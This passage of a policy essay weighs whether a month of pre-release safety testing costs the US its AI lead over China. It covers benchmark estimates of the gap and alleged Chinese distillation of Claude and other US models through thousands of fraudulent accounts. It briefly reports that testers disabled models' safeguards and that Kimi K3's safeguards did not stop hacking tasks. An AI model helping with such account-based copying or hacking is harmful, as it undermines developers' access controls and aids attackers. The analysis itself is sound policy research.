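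Delays may also affect hiring and retention. Some engineers may prefer a company that ships quickly, but Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many of them came because of some responsible practice it was known for. Although he has an interest in saying so, his account is a reason not to assume that careful testing drives staff away.

The carry-over could also be zero. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, taking chips from customers doesn't change the date of any new capability, because the supply of chips is treated as already committed and lost sales never shrink it. That assumption is reasonable for a delay of a few weeks but much less so over several years, because customers help pay for the next data centre.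 If Leicht is right that customers and research compete for scarce chips, a late launch could speed up the next model, making *f* negative for a while.

Testing might also save time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A 30-day review with a one-in-three chance of preventing a 90-day setback would add no delay on average. Parrack is writing about slowing research, though, and a test at the end of the process comes too late to prevent a failed training run.

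Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also reaches a low figure, but it measures the lead in compute instead of days. The essay puts the outside testers' budgets at a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. People at AI companies suggested a figure ten times higher, about 1 per cent of training costs, after including complexity, staff and delay. The essay adds another 1 per cent for the next round of rules and concludes that a tenfold American advantage in compute would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

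The essay equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, so the loss is three to six days, far less than the 30 days in the simplest version of the calculation. The bills it discusses required companies to run evaluations and disclose their safety policies. But a rule that made companies hold a finished model for a month would cause a longer delay, unless the month overlapped with launch preparation.

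### When AI does the research

So far a day has been worth the same whenever it falls. If AI is speeding up AI research, later days are worth more.

The length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. At that rate, the longest task they can complete grows by about 10 per cent in a month. If research ran twice as fast, it would grow by 22 per cent. A 30-day delay would still be 14 per cent of a seven-month lead, but it would correspond to a gap in ability about twice as large. An opponent of testing can therefore accept every percentage in the table and still believe that a month's delay matters more than it used to.

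It is less certain that the speedup has begun. Amodei is sure that it has, and Anthropic's benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a steeper trend than their predecessors. But IFP also notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Using more AI in research may not speed up progress, because data shortages could slow it, or gains in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

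If research is accelerating, the difference between a release delay and a development delay grows, because a development delay holds up the work that is speeding up.

Lifland has estimated how much the researchers' wait would delay AI automation. If a company held every new model back from AI research for 14 days, then in the median case full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei has proposed, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Postponing a single large training run by six weeks would cause a delay of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

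They make *f* = 0.25 look high. In Lifland's modelling, six weeks without a training run set later progress back by about 6 per cent of that time. A release delay doesn't stop a training run or take a model away from researchers, so its carry-over should be smaller still, unless the lost sales matter a great deal.

The total loss also grows more slowly than *n* × *f* × *d*. By the time AI research is fully automated, it is about the length of one wait, even though every new model has gone through one, presumably because researchers can still use the previous model during each wait. The second milestone slips by about twice as much, so the loss does grow, but multiplying by the number of models overstates it.

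### Saving the lead or spending it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that every month of lead matters. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would bring a decisive military advantage, and that a few months could separate the winner from the loser if progress became fast enough. He also argued that countries in a close race will drop their safety precautions, while a country with a two-year lead can slow down at the most dangerous point. He thought the United States might have to give up six months of its lead at that point to be surer that its systems were safe.

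Aschenbrenner wants to save the lead and use some of it later, while the AI Futures Project wants to use it sooner. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. If that failed, he would have American companies resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". On this view, if the United States still has a seven-month lead when dangerous systems arrive, it has wasted seven months in which people could have worked on safety.

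Amodei's position is between theirs. According to Bauschard, he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. He also says that slowing down is more useful now than it used to be. Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones might misbehave, whereas researchers can learn this from today's models. This is an argument for preserving the lead early and using it for safety work later. Aschenbrenner could accept that argument and still disagree with Amodei about whether it is time to start using the lead.

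The US lead leaves little time for safety work. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on making models reliably do what their developers intend could greatly reduce the danger. That is longer than the lead, whether it is four months or seven, so by his own rule the United States can't take that much time alone. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on the compute used for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the runaway phase of AI development by about a year, and they doubt that a year would be enough. The United States could delay for a year without losing its lead only if China slowed down too, either by agreement or because it had less to copy.

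Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts safety strategies by the time available for them. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and determined action by the US government might provide one to three. A leading company relying only on its own lead might have two to nine months. Current estimates of the US lead over China fall within that last range, although the company's nearest rival may well be American. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which considers leads of one to twelve months, warns that such a plan has too few resources to ensure a high degree of safety.

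On Greenblatt's scale, a 30-day loss changes little, since it cuts a seven-month lead to six months or a four-month lead to three. A 90-day loss cuts a four-month lead to about one month, which is below the range.

A country might also win back the time it loses to a delay. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which could make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company would then gain 0.9 days on its rival every day and recover from a 30-day delay in about 33 days. That rate is probably too high for the present. If American companies had held this advantage for the past two years, they would have gained more than 21 months, three times the larger estimate of the lead. Either the advantage is new or copying has cancelled most of it. But Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does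 more of the research, so the estimate may be more accurate for the next few years than for the last few.

In Gan's model, a company can lower the risk of catastrophe without postponing any new capability by moving chips from customers to safety research. Doing this early cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. These results are within one percentage point of the best policy tested that also cuts capability research. The starting risks are assumptions, so the useful finding is that cutting capability research as well adds little.

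A release delay could work in much the same way if the company studied the model's faults using the chips that would otherwise have served customers. But a rule that only sets a launch date doesn't require this. The company could instead use those chips to build a stronger model. The delay would then give testers and outside defenders more time with the current model, but the company would also finish the next one sooner.

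## Benchmark measurements of the gap

Estimates from October and November 2026 put Chinese models two to nine months behind American ones. In *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, says that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been about two to three months behind since. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns that the gap could reach nine months as American export controls and measures against distillation take effect. Zhang's figure is an expert's impression and Ahmed's is a forecast, so neither measures the present gap.

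The newest measurements of the gap are scores. Park (2026), writing in South Korea's Electronic Times on October 26, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the overall index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, three points behind the best American model. DeepSeek came second in a cybersecurity evaluation. Earlier that month, China Daily reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, that Chinese models trailed by about 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May. Chinese developers clearly made fast progress during 2026. But these scores don't measure the gap in months, and researchers have mostly applied the methods that do to earlier models.

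### Turning scores into months

To estimate how many months one model is behind another, researchers need a single scale, but they have run few models on all the same tests. Examiners face this problem when students take different exams, since 60 per cent on a hard exam may be better than 80 per cent on an easy one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, solves it by using all the right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students at the same time.

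In the simplest version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time, and each further unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7. Once every model has a score on this scale, anyone can look up when an American model first passed the score that a Chinese model has just reached.

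The research group Epoch AI uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and counted back to the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and was never shorter than four. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The newest models in this comparison date from December 2025. Because the seven-month average covers three years, including a long gap at the start, it is wrong to quote it as the current lead.

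Epoch AI later compared open-weight models with closed ones from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found that the open models were four months behind on average. Since the leading open models are mostly Chinese, this is close to a comparison of China with the United States. A Mozilla report gives the same figure, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

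Epoch's four-month estimate depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Its researchers recomputed the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If they had required the open model to score higher outright, the gap would have been six months. Epoch also warns that both estimates may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

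### What two governments measured

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in April 2026, and reported on May 1 that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI judged the model roughly equal to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The tests used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI fitted the formula above to the results and scaled the scores so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

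On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looks about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper puts the model three to six months behind the best. The Council on Foreign Relations noted this in an article and saw no sign in V4 that the gap was shrinking.

The eight-month figure comes largely from three of the nine benchmarks. V4 Pro solved 32 per cent of a set of cybersecurity challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent. V4 Pro scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another language, and 46 to 79 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. It was at most seven percentage points behind on the other six. CAISI gives each field equal weight, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so the three benchmarks with large gaps account for roughly half of V4 Pro's result.

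Outsiders can't easily check those three. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 tasks semi-private. The cybersecurity set draws on public challenges, but CAISI selected them and used only some to estimate V4 Pro's score. In the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter thought DeepSeek had probably tuned its model to public benchmarks. The commenter also gave a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests "only the US government can run", and thought a Chinese testing body might well reach the opposite result.

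This is a fair complaint about transparency, but it doesn't show bias. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and one of the two private ones belongs to an independent foundation. Keeping a test private is the best protection against developers who train for it, though it means readers have to trust whoever runs the test.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a smaller gap. NDTV reports that in the institute's comparison, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai launched in June 2026, perform about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months. The comparison leaves out Chinese models whose weights are not public.

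The British and American figures are close, at seven and eight months. But UK AISI sees the gap closing, while CAISI's trend lines show it widening, according to The Decoder. Epoch's results also suggest a slight widening for open models, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

### Why a percentage is not a time

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, measures the gap by users' votes on Arena. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100.

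Converting 39 points into months requires knowing how fast the best rating rises, which the percentage doesn't include. If it rises by 10 points a month, the Chinese model is about four months behind, and if it rises by 30, the model is less than six weeks behind.

The index describes the gap as effectively closed, yet the US lead of 2.7 per cent is larger than the 1.7 per cent that Abiri quotes for February 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports that the best closed model's lead over the best open one has also grown, from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent. American and Chinese models swapped first place several times in between, so neither change is good evidence of a trend.

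Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages fell much further during 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives an average gap of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. The October figure was 3 per cent. This fall does not necessarily mean that Chinese developers are fewer months behind. If an American model scores 60, 80, 90 and 95 out of 100 on a test in successive half-years, and a Chinese model gets the same scores six months later, the Chinese model trails by 25 per cent, then 11, then 5, although it is always six months behind. The percentage shrinks because the American model's gains get smaller as its score approaches 100.

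### The dispute over Kimi K3

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by the summer of 2026, the main disagreement in AI security was over how quickly China was catching up. GLM-5.2 had just reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents, and AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) suggested that it might finally be closing the gap. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16.

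K3 was the largest open-weight model yet. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those models had been public for 49, 7 and 37 days, respectively. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third on its general index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggested that the American lead had shrunk to weeks. scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months, or about five to seven weeks, behind the nearest American models on that index. Trend lines through both countries' models gave a gap of nearly three months, with the Chinese line overtaking the American one in late 2027.

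scaling01 doesn't trust that index as a measure of general ability, because 58 per cent of its weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems. ECI seemed a better guide, but Epoch had not yet scored K3. A conversion from the Artificial Analysis score gave an ECI of 158.3. When Epoch's first results arrived, K3 turned out to be weaker on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Using these results, scaling01 lowered the estimate to 155.5, which put K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The ECI trend lines gave 6.1 months and never crossed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had a median estimate of six months.

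A week after the launch, the two governments' testers published results on cyber capabilities, which Moonshot's benchmarks had left out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the best American models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 hacking tasks, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The strongest American models achieved the most serious outcome on an average of 20 tasks, and K3 on none. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

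These tests show that a high rank in coding doesn't guarantee a similar rank in hacking, the ability that prompted the American review scheme. But they are preliminary. K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. The assessment also doesn't convert the difference into months.

The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. For a member of the public who wants help with hacking, the American models' practical advantage over K3 is therefore smaller than these scores suggest, and K3 may even be more useful.

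On balance, K3 had nearly caught up in the kinds of work that most users pay for, and was about half a year behind on broader measures. DeepSeek's second place in October's cybersecurity ranking suggests that the gap in that field may have narrowed since. However, if the ranking used public versions of the American models, they may have scored lower because they refused some tasks.

### Why the figures differ

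The measured gap depends most on the choice of tasks. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in late 2025, the model scored 89.3 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 89.8 for GPT-5. On a cybersecurity benchmark, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0 and GPT-5 scored 73.5. An index could therefore have shown almost no gap or a large one, depending on which kind of test it used, and been accurate about what it tested in either case.

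Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks by training on similar problems until the score rises. Epoch thinks open-weight developers probably do this more aggressively, which would explain why their models do worse on private tests. Training on American models' outputs might produce similarly uneven results. In either case, public benchmarks understate the gap on tasks that developers haven't trained their models for.

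Test conditions also affect scores. CAISI capped each model at one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and half that on a standard software benchmark. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A cap is a sensible way to keep a comparison fair, but it puts models that need long reasoning at a disadvantage, and scaling01 considers K3's reasoning less efficient than that of its American rivals. CAISI notes that its scores on the software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in test conditions.

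Uneven release dates change the measured gap even when no developer's ability changes. The gap grows by a day every day between Chinese releases, as the best Chinese model ages, then drops when a new model comes out, sometimes by months. If Moonshot were the only Chinese developer, its usual six months between major releases could make the gap up to half a year larger just before a launch than just after it. Several Chinese companies release models at different times, which reduces these swings but doesn't eliminate them.

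Delays to Chinese releases may soon widen the gap. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. New American limits on renting chips abroad could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases if it loses all its overseas computing power. Chinese progress has not stopped, since Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November. But if these delays happen, the measured American lead will probably grow in 2027, whether or not American companies spend a month on testing.

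Measurements also miss unreleased models. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, would score about 161 on ECI, well above K3. The Chinese trend line would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview. Chinese companies have unfinished and unreleased models too, and outsiders know even less about those.

scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so close in July partly because American companies were holding back stronger models while the rules on release were uncertain. In the same analyst's rough estimate, American safety testing could hide another month of the lead, about as long as the review in the June order. If this is right, those who cite the small gap as a reason to stop testing are partly citing a result of testing.

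### Can these methods detect two to six weeks?

None of these methods can reliably detect a change of two to six weeks. The estimates depend on several choices that reasonable people could make differently, and each of those choices changes the result by more than six weeks.

| Estimate | Choice | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open and closed models, early 2026 | Require the open model to score higher outright | From 4 months to 6 |
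| Epoch AI's US–China method, applied to GLM-5.1, April 2026 | Stop treating scores within one point as equal | From under 5 months to 8 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Use DeepSeek's benchmarks | From 8 months to about 2 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3, July 2026 | Use the Artificial Analysis index instead of ECI | From about 5 months to about 1.5 |

The second row shows that a difference of 0.06 ECI points, far smaller than the error in either model's score, can change a single estimate of the gap by more than three months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 when it came out in April 2026, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.00. If the two scores count as equal, the gap starts in November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro moved clearly ahead of that level. Otherwise, it starts with GPT-5's release.

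The errors in the scores are large compared with a few weeks of progress. According to scaling01, OpenAI's best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year and Anthropic's by about 25. At those rates, two weeks adds between half a point and one point, and six weeks adds between 1.6 and 2.9. The 90 per cent range for K3's score ran from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's May scores, the bottom of that range is just below GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the top is just below GPT-5.5, from April 2026. K3 could therefore have been anywhere from just under three months to just over seven months behind.

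CAISI's margins of error look better. Scores on its scale rose by roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin on V4 Pro's score equals about two weeks in either direction, and the margin on the difference between two such scores equals about three. In principle, CAISI could detect a six-week change if it ran the same tests under the same conditions every time. But the margin covers only statistical error, and the choice of benchmarks for V4 Pro shifted the result by six months.

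Averaging over many models would help, but collecting enough of them would take years. Suppose the gap varies by about two months from one leading Chinese release to the next, for reasons unrelated to testing. This is a guess, but a modest one given the ranges above. For a six-week change to be twice its standard error, a researcher would need about 17 leading Chinese releases before a testing rule and another 17 after it. A two-week change would require about 150 on each side. At least four Chinese models took the national lead in Epoch's table during the first five months of 2026, or roughly ten a year. At that pace, detecting a six-week change would take nearly two years of data on each side of the rule, and detecting a two-week change would take fifteen. The researcher would still have to separate the rule's effect from those of chip controls and other changes over the same period.

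Benchmarks are therefore poorly suited to measuring how a short test affects the US lead. No published measurement can support or rule out the claim that a month of testing has already reduced it. The companies' own records would be much more precise. A developer knows the day it finished a model, the day the testers finished with it and the day customers got it, so it could state the delay to within a day.

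## Evidence that Chinese companies train on US models' outputs

Delaying an American release reduces the lead less if Chinese developers are waiting for the same model. American companies and officials have accused at least seven Chinese developers of distilling American models. If the accusations are true, some Chinese progress can begin only when an American model becomes available, and the share *s* in the earlier calculation is above zero. The size of *s* depends partly on how much one model can learn from another's answers.

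### How distillation works

In the original distillation method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student model learns the teacher's probabilities. Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible token a probability. Training adjusts the student to minimise −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*), where *p*(*w*) and *q*(*w*) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token *w*. If the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "therefore" 0.3, the student learns both numbers from a single example.

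The researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* that customers of a closed model can't do this because the service doesn't give them the information they need. They see only the token the teacher chose, so the student minimises −log *q* for that token alone. The result is similar over many examples, since the teacher chooses "so" about 60 per cent of the time, but the student needs much more text.

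Developers mostly use the copied text in the second of three training stages. They first train a model on general text, then on worked examples, and finally through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that copied examples give a model a good start, but the big gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

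A student model easily learns its teacher's style and format. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that some Chinese models say they are Claude because they have picked up phrases that recur in Claude's text. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is the most valuable thing to copy, but American companies now mostly hide or summarise it.

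Distillation transfers broad knowledge less well, especially to a small student model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, that were trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3 per cent and a student with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5 and the same student scored 49.1. The gap doesn't depend only on the subject, because on AIME, a harder mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 and the student 55.5. Lee, Zhou and colleagues warn in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* that distillation can also make models less reliable on new or complex tasks, but they give this as a reason to study distillation, not as a result.

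Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but the evidence is thin. One of its better examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of the method. If distillation tripled what a company could achieve with its compute, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would shrink to about 3.3-fold. That would be a large gain, but Epoch AI doubts that distillation could make up for the whole disadvantage.

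### What the American companies allege

OpenAI began to complain privately about distillation soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Defense One (2026) quotes another passage from OpenAI's statement, in which the company says it saw signs of new and better-disguised attempts. In neither passage does OpenAI say how much text DeepSeek collected. In April, Yusuf Mahmood wrote in testimony to the same committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

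In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It said it could link each campaign to a company with high confidence, in Moonshot's case because account data matched the public profiles of senior staff.

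In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic's list of accused Chinese developers had grown to seven, and its figure for Alibaba had grown fivefold (Anthropic, 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*).

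| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
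| MiniMax | over 13 million | named, no count |
| SenseTime | not named | named, no count |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's average. It is also unclear how much of the increase since February comes from new activity and how much from better detection.

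Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic says that other companies saw the same activity in some cases, but it competes with the developers it accuses and wants tighter limits on China's access to chips. In its February report, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for those limits. These interests are a reason to be careful with its claims about how much Chinese models gained, but a weaker reason to doubt that the exchanges took place, because the accusations are specific and OpenAI and Google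 report the same practice.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In April, the White House accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to copy US AI models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). The memo, by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, didn't name any companies. Kratsios also conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported.

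On July 22, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that he presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to train K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had enough time to do so.

Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, joked in reply that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports his post and objections from outside experts, who pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Xian's starting date is too late, because Fable 5 first came out on June 9. But it was then unavailable for 19 days, so Moonshot could have used it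 for about 18 days before announcing K3.

That is enough time to collect text and perhaps add a little late training, but too little for Fable 5 to explain much of K3's ability. Lambert thinks Fable's outputs probably had no effect on K3's training. Anthropic's September report doesn't support Kratsios here either. It says that the vast majority of the almost 300,000 customer requests that Moonshot passed to Claude in those ten days went to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and it describes attempts to copy Fable only in Z.ai's case. But Xian's joke leaves open whether Moonshot trained K3 on Opus's outputs, and the report is fairly strong evidence that Moonshot was collecting Opus's reasoning for training.

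The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In July it said China's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September the commerce ministry said the American claims had no basis in fact or law, the Chinese business outlet Caixin (2026) reported.

The state newspaper Global Times had not received a reply from Alibaba when it published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who says that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to kick away the ladder. Distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate when a company uses its own models. But Tian's argument is about whether copying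 is wrong, while the effect of a release delay depends on whether copying happens and how much it helps.

### How much of Chinese progress is copied

Nobody has published what share of any Chinese model's ability came from copying, and the number of exchanges is a crude substitute. In February, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is far more than Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens of worked examples. Lambert still didn't think distillation was crucial to the later stages of the Chinese companies' training, and he dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible.

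The September figures weaken Lambert's argument about volume, because DeepSeek's count is now about 80 times higher. Under his assumption about length, Alibaba's exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though the total could be much lower if many were short. His other reasons still hold. Researchers often find that training on a particular teacher model's text makes the student model worse, and working out how to use that text takes skill and experiments. Lambert also thinks copying has become less important as companies do more reinforcement learning.

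The Zyphra researcher makes a similar case but overlooks another way Chinese companies use American models. The researcher says the hard part of reinforcement learning is building good environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build such environments, and that Z.ai used it to write tasks, test solutions and judge answers. This isn't distillation in the usual sense, since Claude was used to create and grade the tasks. It still depends on access to an American model, so a low estimate of the benefit from distillation could understate what Chinese companies would lose without that access.

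K3 may have scored poorly on hacking because copying Claude taught it little about the subject. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about coding, general knowledge and agent tasks. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so the copied text would have contained little about hacking. A simpler explanation could also fit the scores, which is that Moonshot focused on the work its customers pay for. Anthropic's own research casts some doubt on the copying explanation, because it found that training on copied reasoning can improve a model's abilities in hacking and biology even when the text hardly mentions them. Anthropic gave no figures for that improvement.

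Even Anthropic treats distillation as one of several reasons that Chinese developers stay close behind. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that distillation helps them stay "right on our heels". But Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, calls access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that the United States can control. In May 2026, Anthropic forecast a US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington stopped both distillation and the leaks in its chip controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic is lobbying for those measures, and its forecast doesn't specify how many of those months would come from stopping distillation.

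A Chinese developer could measure how much training on US models' outputs affects its own model by training it once with those outputs and once without, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

### Release starts the copying

A company that relies on customer access can't copy a model before its release. The best evidence on how soon copying starts is Anthropic's report that MiniMax, whose campaign was already under way, "pivoted within 24 hours" of a new Claude model's release and moved nearly half its traffic to it. Z.ai was collecting reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 in June, and that model had come out only on May 28.

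The speed matters because if Chinese companies took three months to get round to each new American model, they might start on the same day whether or not it had spent 30 days in review. A company that starts within a day of release gets whatever it wanted from that model nearly 30 days later because of the review.

Suppose an American developer finishes a model on March 1, and a Chinese company needs three months to train a competing model on its outputs. If the American model is released immediately, the Chinese one will be ready on June 1. If a 30-day review delays the release, the Chinese model will be ready around July 1. The gap between the two releases is still three months, but the American developer has had four months to work on its next model before the Chinese company catches up with this one. A release delay can therefore lengthen the American lead in development for abilities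 that a rival has to copy, but not for those it develops itself.

Restricting access to a model appears to prevent this sort of copying while the restriction lasts. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the public. This is consistent with copiers needing ordinary customer access, though Anthropic can report only the attempts it detects. The restriction also protects Mythos 5 only partially, because ordinary customers can use its public version, Fable 5.

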